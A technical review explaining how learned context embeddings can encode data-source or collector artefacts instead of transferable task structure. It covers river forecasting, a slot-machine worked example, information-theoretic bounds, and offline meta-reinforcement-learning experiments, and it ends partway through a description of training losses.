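# Shortcut Learning in Learned Context Embeddings

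## What a context embedding is, and what it can learn by mistake

A context embedding is a short list of numbers, or vector, that a machine-learning model receives along with its ordinary input to help it distinguish between the cases it has to serve. One model may have to work for many hospitals, robots or rivers, and the same input can call for a different output in each. Engineers want the vector to describe the case itself, such as how heavy a robot's arm is or how fast the soil drains. During training, however, the vector can instead come to encode which dataset an example came from, or traces of how the data was collected. The model then does well on the sources of its training data and badly on sources that were sampled differently. Researchers call this kind of failure shortcut learning.

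In river forecasting, for example, the task is to predict how much water passes a point on a river each day, given the recent weather. Heavy rain on thin mountain soil reaches the river within hours, while the same rain on deep sand may hardly change the flow. Instruments called gauges measure this flow, but Lima, Deck and colleagues (2024) point out in *Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* that most river basins in many regions have no gauge. So forecasters often have to predict the flow of a river where nobody has ever measured it.

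### One shared model, one vector per river

The common design is ŷ = f(x, z), where x is the current input, z is the context embedding and ŷ is the prediction. For a river, x is the last months of rain, temperature and sunshine, and ŷ is today's flow. All rivers share f, a neural network, and training fits its weights (its adjustable numbers) to data from all the rivers together. Only z is specific to each river and stays the same from day to day. The simplest way to give z to the network is to append it to each day's weather.

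Hydrologists long got their best forecasts by calibrating a separate model for each river. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*, trained a single network on 531 basins in the United States. A basin is the land that drains into a river. The network did better than models that others had calibrated for each basin separately. Its context embedding z came from 27 known attributes of each basin, such as soil, vegetation and climate. One layer turned the list of attributes a into z = σ(Wa + b), where training sets W and b, and σ maps every entry to a value between 0 and 1. Each entry opens or closes one part of the network's memory, so basins with similar embeddings use similar parts of the network.

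Good attributes are scarce in much of the world, and for a robot or a laboratory, nobody may know which attributes to list. Researchers are therefore interested in getting z from data, and there are three methods for doing so.

*Accurate Hydrologic Modeling Using Less Information* (Shalev, El-Yaniv and colleagues, 2019) replaced the attributes with a table that gave each of 528 basins a row of 20 numbers, which training adjusted along with the shared weights. The forecasts matched those made with attributes. But rows are looked up only by the river's name, so a new river has none, and Shalev and colleagues call the method "inapplicable" where no flow measurements exist. One could copy the row of a similar river, but finding one requires information that isn't in the table. *Utilizing Earth Foundation Models to Enhance the Simulation Performance of Hydrological Models* (2026) finds basins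 similar to a target river's by comparing their attributes, or vectors from an Earth-observation model, and trains on those basins.

**A context encoder.** This is a second network that computes z from a sample of data. In the standard version, the conditional neural process, the sample is a set of n input-output pairs, and

z = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ, yᵢ),

as *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes* (2026) sets out. The network h turns each pair into a vector, the average becomes z, and a decoder predicts from z and a new x. Because of the averaging, the order of the pairs does not matter and their number can vary. *Context is Everything* (2022) applies the same recipe to moving systems, where each item in the sample is a state, an action and the state that followed. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025)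 the encoder takes the most recent observations and actions, and it trains on how well its vector helps to predict the next observation.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes such an encoder as an amortised estimator, meaning it predicts the parameters that an ordinary statistical fit would have reached with enough data from the case at hand. Most of the computation happens once, in training, and a new source then gets its vector immediately, provided it supplies the right kind of sample. In *Basin2Vec*, Talha, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an encoder that uses maps of weather and terrain but no flow records, so it works for a river without a gauge. They had to leave a rival encoder out of their test on unseen rivers because it needs flow records from the river being tested. An encoder also returns a vector for any sample in the right format, however strange, and the vector alone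 doesn't show that the sample was strange.

**A fitted vector.** Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Context Adaptation via Meta-Learning*, start every new task with z₀ = 0 and take a gradient step, the small change that most reduces the error on a few labelled examples:

z = z₀ − α ∇_z (1/M) Σ L(f(xₘ, z₀), yₘ).

L is the error on one example, M is the number of examples, and α is the step size. The shared weights stay frozen during this step. Training has already adjusted them so that one or two steps in z are enough. *Generalizing to New Physical Systems via Context-Informed Dynamics Model* (2022) also learns only a small vector for each new system, and a shared matrix converts that vector into changes to the network's weights. Either method can work for a river that was absent from training if someone has measured its flow for a while. Without any measurements, there is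 no error to reduce, so z stays at zero.

A river without a gauge has no flow records, so only an encoder that doesn't need them can produce a vector specific to that river. How useful the vector is depends on what the encoder learned in training.

### Shortcuts, artefacts and names

The term shortcut learning comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which grouped failures previously known by names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. The paper sorts the rules a network might learn by which data they work on. Some work only on the training data, which is ordinary overfitting. Others, including both shortcuts and the intended solution, also work on new data of the same kind. Only the intended solution still works when the test data differ systematically from the training data.

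Their toy case is a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scored well on new pictures with the same layout and fell to guessing when the shapes moved, so it had learned location. Shape would have worked too, as would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language account by three of the same researchers, stresses that the training set-up gave no reason to prefer shape. (Why training often goes for the shortcut is a matter for theory.)

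Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that is a closer parallel to context embeddings. It worked on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from other hospitals. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and could make a fair guess at the diagnosis from that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

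A *data source* is one site, laboratory, device, robot or collector that supplied part of the data. *Sampling* covers who or what collected a source's data, where, how often and with which instrument. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from rewards, sampling also includes the *behaviour policy*, the rule used to choose actions during recording. A *dataset artefact* is a regularity that the sampling produced. *Transferable structure* is a regularity in what the data describe, and it still holds when the sampling changes. A *shortcut* here means a decision rule that works on the training sources and fails when an artefact changes.

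Real river records contain both transferable structure and artefacts, sometimes combined in the same number. The delay between rainfall and rising water depends on slope and soil, which is transferable structure. But Lima and colleagues found that their flow records followed each gauge's local time while their weather data followed universal time. They shifted the flow records to match, on the admittedly coarse assumption that flow is constant through the day. Without such a correction, the apparent delay at each gauge includes its time-zone offset, and an embedding that encodes the whole delay encodes that offset too.

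Ideally, similar sources have similar embeddings z. *Neural Context Flows for Meta-Learning of Dynamical Systems* (2024) fitted vectors to simulated systems that differed in the strength of gravity. Systems with similar gravity ended up with similar vectors, and a new system with gravity 14.75 landed close to a training system with 14.83. At the opposite extreme, an embedding is a *source identifier*, which only labels its own source and provides no information about an unseen one.

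### Three ways to fail the river without a gauge

If z identifies the source river, the shared network has stored each training river's behaviour in its weights, and z only selects which behaviour to use. This problem is obvious with a table, where an ungauged river has no entry, but harder to see with an encoder. An encoder that has learned to recognise the training rivers still gives a new river a vector, either close to that of a known river or between those of several, and f forecasts from that vector. Some training objectives encourage this kind of recognition. The rival encoder that Talha and colleagues left out of their unseen-river test is trained to treat different years of one river as related and different rivers as unrelated, which it can do by recognising the river. Basin2Vec pushes the vectors of two rivers apart less strongly when the rivers are similar in size and shape.

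A different failure occurs when z describes how the data were collected. For example, the mountain rivers in the training data might have rainfall from ground stations, and the lowland rivers smoother satellite estimates. An encoder could then learn that smooth rainfall means a slow river. The ungauged river lies in remote mountains where only satellites measure rain, so it would get a lowland vector and its flood forecast would come too late. This z does more than name the training rivers, because it also applies to new ones, and it would be right about them as long as the link between instrument and landscape held. That link breaks under a *context shift*, a change between training and use in how the encoder's input data are collected.

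In the third failure the model ignores z. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, define the complete form of this as

I(ŷ; D | x, θ) = 0,

where D is the sample from the task, θ the shared weights and I the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In words: once the input and the weights are fixed, the sample has no influence on the prediction. This can happen because the vector does not depend on the sample, or because the predictor does not depend on the vector. Their example is a network that estimates how far an object has turned from its standard position. With few training objects it can recognise each one in the image and recall its standard position, and so never needs the sample. For an unfamiliar object it has nothing to recall. A river model can do the same if the weather alone gives the river away, as an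 alpine winter might. A perfect description of the ungauged river would then make no difference to the forecast.

Designers still guard against this third failure. *MAVEN* (2026), a method for flying quadrotor drones under changing conditions, adds a loss term to keep the encoder from mapping all tasks to a single point. This is a sensible precaution, but an encoder that gives each task an arbitrary label also produces vectors that are far apart, so spread-out vectors are not evidence that the embedding describes the tasks usefully.

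### Known sources and new sources

A *known-source test* uses unseen data from sources that appeared in training, such as later years of the same rivers. A *new-source test* uses sources that were not in the training data. Lima and colleagues call these generalisation across time and generalisation across basins. Kratzert and colleagues ran only the known-source test, and said so.

The known-source test cannot distinguish a vector that describes a river from one that only names it. If ten rivers have ten distinct vectors and these are replaced with any other ten distinct vectors, a flexible enough network can learn to give exactly the same forecasts, because the new vectors still identify each river. With short records, a real description may still score somewhat better, since the network can then pool similar rivers. The test also cannot reveal that a vector describes the sampling. Geirhos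 and colleagues note that the usual held-out test assumes that both the sampling mechanism and the process behind the data stay the same. Next year's record comes from the same gauge with the same clock, so a rule that relies on the clock still works.

A model that ignores its context vector z is easier to detect. If swapping the vectors of two known rivers leaves the forecasts unchanged, the model was not using them. If the forecasts change, the model uses z, but it may use it only to identify the river.

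*Basin2Vec* shows that scores on known sources can fail to reveal a large difference in performance on new ones. Talha and colleagues removed parts of their encoder one at a time and scored each version on a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than always predicting the river's average flow. On known rivers, the median score was 0.635 without the terrain branch and 0.634 without the data on basin size and shape. On unseen rivers, the same two versions scored 0.404 and 0.064. This gap does not prove that the weaker version had learned names, because it may have lacked information that new rivers require.

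A drop in score on new sources does not prove that a model has learned a shortcut. Lima and colleagues' network scored 0.64 across time and 0.34 across basins, but a physics-based model with no learned embedding also dropped, from 0.56 to 0.30, in the same two experiments. Some of the network's drop may therefore come from the difficulty of the task.

Only a river with a gauge can serve as a test, as Lima and colleagues observe, so a new-source test has to hold out a gauged river and treat it as ungauged. If that river belongs to the same measuring network as the training rivers, its data share their artefacts, and an embedding that describes the sampling can pass. The test can expose such an embedding only if the held-out river was also sampled differently.

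### What each kind of study can contribute

Theoretical analysis can show that training permits a shortcut, and under which assumptions it favours one, but not how often those assumptions hold in practice. In controlled experiments, researchers change one thing, for example by giving each river a random vector in place of its attributes, or by planting an artefact in the data. They can then attribute a change in the score to that one thing, though usually in a simpler setting than the real one. In tests across sources, researchers run a trained model on data that someone else collected, and so measure the drop in performance that a user would see. These tests tend to leave the cause of the drop unclear, because a new source differs from the old ones in many ways at once.

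Audits examine what a trained model's embeddings contain. The usual tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a given property, such as the source, from the embedding. If a probe can identify the measuring agency from a river's vector, the vector contains information about the agency, but the flow forecast may not depend on it. To test whether it does, auditors change that part of the vector, leave the rest alone, and check whether the forecast changes.

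## Theory: why training can prefer the artefact

Training adjusts a context encoder to minimise the shared model's average error on the training sources. If an artefact distinguishes those sources better than the transferable structure does, the encoder with the lowest error reads the artefact. This can happen even when training works correctly, as can be checked by hand in an example with two tasks.

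### Two machines and two collectors

Suppose each of two tasks is a slot machine with a left lever L and a right lever R. Each pull pays a coin with probability 0.7 on machine 1 and 0.3 on machine 2, whichever lever is pulled. One person recorded the data from machine 1 and, out of habit, pulled L 90% of the time. Someone else recorded the data from machine 2 and pulled R 90% of the time. The payout rates are transferable structure, and the habits are an artefact.

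The context encoder receives one transition, consisting of a lever and a result (coin or no coin). Its vector should identify the machine for the shared model. Both machines are equally common, so by Bayes' rule the best guess comes from combining the log-odds of the two observations. An observation's log-odds is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely it is on one machine than on the other. This is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the lever and ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 for the result. When the two disagree, as with L and no coin, the total is still 2.20 − 0.85 = 1.35 in favour of the machine indicated by the lever, here machine 1. The best guess therefore always follows the lever and is right 90% of the time.

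That figure holds only while the same two people pull the levers:

| Encoder | Original collectors | Levers pulled at random | Collectors swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the lever | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Reads only the result | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A known-source test would put the lever-reading encoder 20 points ahead.

Longer samples do not necessarily help. Suppose the encoder adds up the log-odds of many independent transitions. After a swap, each transition adds on average 1.76 towards the wrong machine because of the lever and 0.34 towards the right one because of the result, so the log-odds favour the wrong machine more strongly as the sample gets longer. With random pulls, the lever evidence cancels out on average, and the encoder eventually identifies the right machine from the results.

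Rewarding the encoder for good predictions, without requiring it to identify the machine, also makes little difference. An encoder that has seen only an L should assign a probability of 0.66 to a coin on the next pull, while one that has seen only a coin should assign 0.58. Although the lever has no effect on payouts, a past lever predicts future payouts better than a past coin does because it is stronger evidence of which machine is in use.

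Mutual information gives the same comparison in bits, where one bit is enough to identify which of the two equally likely machines is in use. The lever carries 0.531 bits about the machine, and the result alone carries 0.119. Together they carry 0.575, so the result adds only 0.044 bits once an encoder uses the lever. A network that learns to use the lever first therefore has little left to gain in training by learning to use results as well.

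### Splitting the context in two

In *Towards an Information Theoretic Framework of Context-Based Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave this problem a general form, which they call UNICORN. They study offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from recordings and cannot try things out. They recall that Jiachen Li, Quan Vuong and others noticed in 2020 that an encoder may ignore rewards and identify tasks from states and actions if the data collectors behaved very differently.

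UNICORN splits the context X into X_b, the states and actions, and X_t, the rewards and next states that followed. X_b depends mainly on the behaviour policy. Once X_b is known, X_t depends on the task. For an embedding Z, the chain rule of information theory then gives

I(Z;X) = I(Z;X_t|X_b) + I(Z;X_b).

I(Z;X_t|X_b), which Li and colleagues call the primary causality, measures how much the embedding reveals about the outcomes to someone who already knows the states and actions. I(Z;X_b), which they call the lesser causality, measures how much the embedding reveals about the states and actions.

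The split separates transferable structure from artefacts only approximately. Li and colleagues note that if tasks differ in where an episode starts or how the state changes, the recorded states depend on the task as well as the collector. Artefacts can also enter I(Z;X_t|X_b). For rivers, with weather as X_b and flow as X_t, this term is supposed to describe the river, but it also includes the gauges' time-zone offset.

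With M for the task, the central theorem of UNICORN is

I(Z;X_t|X_b) ≤ I(Z;M) ≤ I(Z;X),

which holds, in the theorem's wording, "up to a constant". Li and colleagues treat I(Z;M) as the quantity that a good embedding should maximise. From the theorem they conclude that raising the lower bound is safe, while a method that raises the upper bound I(Z;X) may only be raising I(Z;X_b), the part that carries the collector's habits. They use this to explain why some earlier algorithms cope better than others with a change of collector.

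The short proof of the upper bound assumes the chain M → X → Z, meaning that the encoder gets information about the task only through the context. No processing of X can then add information about M. The assumption holds for an encoder that receives only the sample, but not for a lookup table indexed by the source's name.

The lower bound takes more steps. Li and colleagues first replace I(Z;M) with I(Z;M|X_b), the information about the task that remains when the states and actions are known. The chain assumption lets them rewrite this as I(M;X_t|X_b) − I(M;X_t|Z,X_b). The subtracted part can't exceed the entropy H(X_t|Z,X_b), which is the uncertainty about the outcomes that is left once Z and X_b are known. Collecting the terms gives

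I(Z;M|X_b) ≥ I(Z;X_t|X_b) − H(X_t|M,X_b).

The last term is noise, the uncertainty about the outcome that remains even when the task, state and action are all known. It does not depend on the encoder as long as the dataset is fixed, so Li and colleagues treat it as a constant and drop it. Their proof requires the chain and the fixed dataset, although they describe it as needing no assumptions, unlike earlier proofs. They acknowledge that many of their derivations would not carry over to a system that gathers data as it learns. The proof also requires discrete outcomes, since the entropy of a continuous reward can be negative.

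In the slot machine example, the dropped constant is large. If Z keeps both the lever and the result, I(Z;X_t|X_b) is 0.925 bits but I(Z;M) is only 0.575, so the lower bound is false without its caveat. The randomness of the payouts accounts for 0.881 of the 0.925 bits. The remaining 0.044 bits are the information the result adds about the machine once the lever is known.

Noise is not the only thing missing. The first step of the proof, from I(Z;M) to I(Z;M|X_b), drops a constant of its own, I(M;X_t|X_b). With both constants restored, the theorem's guarantee is

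I(Z;M) ≥ I(Z;X_t|X_b) − H(X_t|X_b),

and for discrete data the right-hand side is never above zero. Mutual information is never negative anyway, so the guarantee is empty. A machine without any noise makes the gap visible. Suppose L always pays and R never does in task 1, the reverse holds in task 2, and the collectors pull at random. An embedding that keeps only the result has I(Z;X_t|X_b) = 1 bit, yet it reveals nothing about the task, because a coin means something different for each lever.

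The decomposition is still useful for comparing encoders. These are the values, in bits, for the original slot machines:

| Z keeps | I(Z;X_t\|X_b) | I(Z;X_b) | I(Z;X) | I(Z;M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.531 |
| Result only | 0.925 | 0.075 | 1 | 0.119 |
| Both | 0.925 | 1 | 1.925 | 0.575 |

The last column poses a problem for the theory. I(Z;M) is supposed to be the goal, but it is far higher for the lever than for the result, because the collector nearly identifies the machine in these data. I(Z;X_t|X_b) is higher for the result than for the lever, as it should be, but an encoder that keeps both does not increase it by dropping the lever. Favouring an encoder that drops the lever requires a penalty on I(Z;X_b), which lowers the score of even the encoder that reads only results by 0.075 bits, because results and levers are correlated in the training data.

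In *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restate these bounds without the words "up to a constant". They call an embedding behaviour-invariant if it has high I(Z;X_t|X_b) and low I(Z;X_b). Of the three encoders above, only the one that reads results fits this definition. Their training objective includes a loss that pulls embeddings of the same task together and pushes those of different tasks apart. They expect this loss to make the embedding depend less on the collector's behaviour, but by Li and colleagues' analysis it maximises I(Z;X), so it may make the embedding depend more on that behaviour.

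### When the data fit more than one explanation

The people who collected the slot-machine data sometimes pulled the other lever. If they had pulled only L on machine 1 and only R on machine 2, a single machine on which L pays 70% of the time and R pays 30% would produce the same data. More recordings of the same kind could never rule out the single machine.

Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2021), in *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, call this MDP ambiguity. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard description of a reinforcement learning task, made up of its states, its actions, and the rules for state changes and rewards. In their example, one recorded path ends at a reward in a blue circle and another ends at a reward in a yellow circle. The paths could come from two tasks with one reward each, or from one task with both rewards. Data are ambiguous if a single MDP, run with two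 different policies, reproduces the data distributions of two different training tasks. They stress that an encoder then cannot learn to distinguish the tasks accurately "even with infinite data".

They also prove a simple condition that rules out ambiguity. For every pair of tasks, at least one combination of state and action must behave differently in the two tasks and occur in the recordings of both. The original slot machines meet this condition, because both levers appear in both records and pay at different rates. The data are therefore enough to tell the machines apart by their payouts, but the best encoder for a single transition still relies on the lever. Meeting the condition ensures that the right evidence is in the data, but training may still favour other evidence.

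Whether a problem is ambiguous depends on the task and on who recorded the data. Dorfman and colleagues expect ambiguity when rewards are sparse and each recording comes from an agent that had already learned its own task, since each agent then visits only its own goal. Inserting a peg into a hole whose position varies is a similar case, but the ambiguity there comes from how the states change. They expect no ambiguity when the difference between tasks shows at almost every step, as with a walking robot whose body shape varies. A system that learns online can also resolve the ambiguity by visiting states that distinguish the tasks.

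The simulations fit this account. Without a correction, the learned policies did poorly in the four of seven environments where ambiguity was expected, including a small grid world and a robot searching for a goal on a semi-circle. The correction made little difference in the other three. On the semi-circle, the uncorrected system treated the first point it reached as the goal, which is a natural thing to learn from recordings of agents that each went to their own goal.

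Dorfman and colleagues propose a correction called policy replaying. For each task, one repeatedly draws a behaviour policy at random from those of all the tasks and records an episode with it. This guarantees identifiable data if, for every pair of tasks, each task's original collector at least sometimes visited a state and action where the two tasks differ. If the tasks differ only in their rewards and the reward rules are known, one can instead take an existing episode from one task and fill in the rewards that another task would have given. Otherwise, as Dorfman and colleagues acknowledge, the method can only guide future data collection. For rivers, it would mean measuring each basin with every instrument in use.

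In the slot machine example, replaying would mean that both people record both machines. The lever would then carry no information about the machine, so the best encoder would read the result. The best accuracy would fall from 90% to 70%, and a developer who looked only at the score on training sources would mistake the better encoder for a worse one.

### Features that are easy to extract

In the cases so far, training preferred the artefact because it was the more reliable sign of the label. Networks can also favour a less reliable feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

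They built artificial data in which they could set the two separately. Each example has a core feature z_c and a shortcut feature z_s, and the sign of either one predicts the label with a chosen accuracy. The network receives

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c,

a list of 100 numbers, where w_s and w_c are random directions. A larger α makes a feature louder in the input and tells the network nothing more about the label. Hermann and colleagues then measured how far a trained network's decisions followed the shortcut, and subtracted the same figure for a statistically optimal classifier. What remains is reliance on the shortcut that the statistics of the data do not justify.

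When both features were 90% accurate, the networks preferred the louder one. If the shortcut was loud enough relative to the core feature, they preferred it even when it was less accurate. When the shortcut was 85% accurate and 64 times as loud as a 90% accurate core feature, the bias grew as Hermann and colleagues added layers. The bias was stronger in networks with nonlinear units than in purely linear ones.

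The effect also appeared in simple pictures of a circle and a square, where colour indicated the label and each shape's size determined its availability. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too much on the larger shape, even when the smaller one predicted the label better.

Hermann and colleagues also give a proof for two-layer networks so wide that a fixed function, the neural tangent kernel, describes how they learn. In this idealised setting, linear networks have no availability bias, but networks with the common ReLU unit do. The proof assumes that the data within each class are tightly clustered, and it approximates the ReLU kernel with a polynomial. Their conclusion that the bias is inevitable in nonlinear networks therefore goes beyond the proof, although the experiments support it.

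All of this concerns ordinary classifiers, so applying it to context encoders is an inference, though a plausible one. A robot's recording may hold dozens of numbers for states and actions at every step and a single number for the reward, so traces of the collector take up much more of the input than the reward does. Suppose the slot-machine collectors had favoured their levers only 65% of the time. The lever's log-odds would be 0.62 against 0.85 for the result, so a perfect statistician would go by the result, but a network that received the lever as fifty large numbers and the result as one small number might go by the lever.

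### Ignoring the context altogether

Training can also produce the opposite failure, in which the model ignores its context. Suppose the slot-machine model predicts the next result, and its input includes the lever the collector is about to pull. That lever alone identifies the machine 90% of the time, so the context can add less to the prediction.

Yin and colleagues call the extreme case memorisation. It can occur when one function can solve all the training tasks without using any samples. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (2020) calls such tasks non-mutually-exclusive.

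*Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* also describes the usual way to prevent this in image classification, which is to shuffle the labels between tasks. If a cat is class 3 in one task and class 1 in the next, the picture alone no longer determines the answer, and the model has to use the sample. Many problems do not allow shuffling. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests prescriptions, where each patient is a task and the medical history is the sample. Nobody can assign drugs to symptoms at random, so the system may learn to recognise the training patients and ignore their histories.

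Yin and colleagues showed the effect with noisy sine curves that differed only in height. Two standard methods, one with a context encoder and one that adapts by gradient steps, learned to infer the height from a few points. When the researchers added a code identifying the height to the input, both methods stopped using the points. In testing, the heights could fall between those seen in training, and the code was random. The encoder method's mean squared error was about 0.9, compared with about 0.1 for a version they had modified to discourage memorisation.

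The harder test was to estimate how far an object has turned, with 50 objects for training and 15 new ones for testing. Each training run either learned to use the sample or memorised the objects. The runs that memorised had lower training error, so choosing the run that best fits the training data would select a model that fails on new objects.

The modification penalises the model for storing information in its weights. Training adds noise to the weights and includes a penalty, β·D_KL(q(θ) ‖ N(0, I)), that grows as their distribution q(θ) moves away from a standard bell curve. A model that memorises 50 objects must store 50 standard positions, while one that uses the sample can store less information. On the new objects, this reduced the encoder method's error from 8.48 to 2.89, whereas weight decay, an ordinary remedy for overfitting, only reduced it to 6.86. The model still memorises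 if β is too small, but it can't store what the task requires if β is too large. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) places models on a spectrum by how much they rely on the sample and how much on what they learned across tasks.

None of this prevents an encoder from reading an artefact. The slot-machine encoder that follows the lever already makes full use of its sample, so a penalty that forces more information to come from the sample wouldn't stop it from following the lever. Shuffling the labels doesn't help either if the sample still shows who collected it.

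### When more shortcut-consistent data helps

Balancing the training data until a shortcut works no better than chance can make things worse, even though it is the obvious remedy when the shortcut works on 90% of the examples. Chou and Hoang (2026) found this in one setting, described in *When Data Imbalance Helps*. They trained small transformers, networks that weigh the items in a sequence against one another, on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was to use the largest number's parity instead. A run counted as a success if, at some checkpoint, the model correctly classified all 2,048 test lists on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

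With two layers and two attention heads, none of 30 runs succeeded when the shortcut held for 50% of the training lists, 13 succeeded when it held for 70%, and 23 succeeded when it held for 90%. With one layer and one head, the trend reversed, with 10 runs succeeding at 50% and none at 90%, where the networks kept using the shortcut until the end of training.

Chou and Hoang propose an explanation called shortcut saturation. When the shortcut fits 90% of the examples, the network soon learns it, and those examples then have almost no error and hardly change the weights. The network still gets the exceptions wrong, so they dominate the updates. The exceptions are outnumbered 9 to 1, and from that ratio alone one would expect them to have a 9 to 1 advantage in influence. In the larger networks, the advantage averaged about 17 to 1 at the end of training. A second layer may give the network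 room to build the true rule alongside the shortcut. Chou and Hoang describe this evidence as correlational and leave causal tests to future work.

The finding has exceptions. In a version with three classes and the largest number as the shortcut, a one-layer network reached 50%, more than any two-layer network. In an easier version with smaller numbers, the two-layer, two-head network succeeded in every run, even on balanced data. Under stronger weight decay, 15 of 21 successful runs later fell back to near-shortcut performance.

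Applying the number-list result to context embeddings is also a large extrapolation. In the number lists, the parity of the sum is always right, so a network that learns it can remove all the remaining error, and the exceptions keep pushing the network towards that rule. On the slot machines, the results are noisy, and no encoder can do better than 90% from a single transition. Reading the results as well as the lever gains only 0.044 bits, so the push to learn them is weak. A 90% imbalance therefore does not in itself protect against shortcut learning. The experiment is better evidence that the outcome depends on the size of the network and the difficulty of the true rule than a reason to leave data unbalanced.

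None of these results can establish how often real training ends in a shortcut. For a single transition from the slot machines, the best encoder uses the result if the collectors' habits are weaker than 70%, and the lever if they are stronger. Only measurements can show whether the habits of the hospitals, robots and gauges in an actual dataset are above or below that threshold. The usual benchmarks are a poor guide, since Dorfman and colleagues observed in 2021 that most studies had used problems in which ambiguity does not arise.

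## Changing who collected the context: offline reinforcement learning

Offline meta-reinforcement learning trains one agent only on recordings from many related tasks, so that it can also handle a new task of the same kind. The agent learns a policy π(a | s, z), which picks an action a from the current state s and a context embedding z. For a new task, a context encoder computes z from a *context*, a sample of that task's transitions (s, a, r, s′), where r is the reward and s′ the next state. The agent's score is its return, the total reward it then earns.

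Ant-Dir is a common test problem in which a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, has to walk in a direction that varies from task to task. It earns more reward the better its movement matches that direction. Researchers usually record each task with an agent that is learning to walk the right way, so both the rewards and the ant's heading in the context indicate the direction. The heading is an artefact of the behaviour policy. Yet an encoder that uses only the heading can pass a test on directions it never saw in training, because the context for a new direction normally comes from an agent that trained on that direction.

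In a simulator, researchers can break this link by having a different policy collect the context while keeping the task and the trained agent the same. This is rarely possible with rivers or hospitals, because each has its own gauge or scanner. Swapping the collection policy is therefore the cleanest controlled test of a context shift.

A new collector changes how much the context reveals about the task, as well as whose behavior it records. For example, an ant that hardly moves earns much the same reward whatever the required direction, so even an ideal encoder could not identify the task from that context. A drop in return after changing the collector can therefore come from a shortcut, a less informative context, or both. Comparing several encoders on equally informative contexts helps separate these causes.

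### Contexts from other tasks' policies

Li and colleagues ran the swap on six families of simulated robot tasks. In four of them the tasks differ in what earns reward, and in the other two (Hopper and Walker) they differ in the robot's physics. For each task, the researchers trained a separate agent from scratch and kept its experience as the dataset, which therefore ranges from random to expert behaviour. They trained each method on 20 tasks and evaluated it on 20 test tasks.

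In the unshifted condition, the context was one trajectory (a recorded run) that matched the training recordings. In the shifted condition, Li and colleagues collected contexts in each test task using policies saved from all the tasks at every stage of training, then averaged the returns. The table gives the returns in both conditions for four ways of training the encoder, which the next part explains. Higher returns are better.

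| | Cheetah direction | Cheetah speed | Ant direction | Hopper | Walker | Arm reaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 1186 → 861 | −22 → −97 | 217 → 173 | 302 → 297 | 308 → 286 | 2424 → 2316 |
| CORRO | 704 → 245 | −37 → −112 | 148 → 120 | 283 → 272 | 277 → 213 | 2468 → 2322 |
| CSRO | 1180 → 458 | −28 → −102 | 276 → 233 | 310 → 301 | 310 → 279 | 2720 → 2801 |
| UNICORN | 1307 → 1296 | −22 → −94 | 267 → 236 | 316 → 304 | 419 → 407 | 2775 → 2604 |

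The damage varies widely between problems. On Hopper no method lost more than 4%, perhaps because a good hop looks similar on a slightly heavier robot, so the collector's habits carry little information about the task. On cheetah speed every method fell to between −94 and −112, including UNICORN, the method Li and colleagues propose. The scores are averages of six training runs, which sometimes differ a lot. FOCAL's 861, for example, has a standard deviation of 253.

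Li and colleagues also isolated the effect of the training loss by repeating the cheetah-direction test with different encoders feeding the same kind of transformer. After the shift, the return fell from 1209 to 652 with FOCAL's loss and from 1233 to 1186 with UNICORN's. It fell from 1177 to −25 with an earlier method that feeds raw recorded transitions to the transformer, without a separately trained embedding. All three performed about the same before the shift, so the usual test would not have revealed the difference.

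### Losses that decide what the embedding keeps

**FOCAL**, which Lanqing Li, Rui Yang and Dijun Luo published in 2021, trains the encoder on pairs of contexts. For contexts from tasks i and j the loss is

‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² if i = j, and β / (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ⁿ + ε) if i ≠ j.

The first expression pulls vectors from the same task together. The second grows when vectors from different tasks come close, so it pushes them apart. The exponent n and the constants β and ε set the strength of the push. FOCAL removes differences between samples of one task, such as those between an early and a late stage of the same collector's training, but not differences between the collectors of different tasks. Heading can therefore separate the ants as well as reward can, so FOCAL relies on contexts in use resembling those in training.

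**CORRO**, by Haoqi Yuan and Zongqing Lu (2022), changes what the encoder has to tell apart. Its loss is

−log [ h(x, z) / Σ h(x\*, z) ],

where x is a recorded transition and h measures how well the vector z fits it. The sum runs over versions x\* of the same transition, one for each task. They share the recorded state and action, and a generator network fills in the reward and next state that another task would have produced. For the slot machines, the candidates would be "L and a coin" and "L and no coin". The lever is the same in both, so storing it doesn't help. The loss removes the reason to store the collector's habits, but it doesn't penalise an encoder that stores them anyway.

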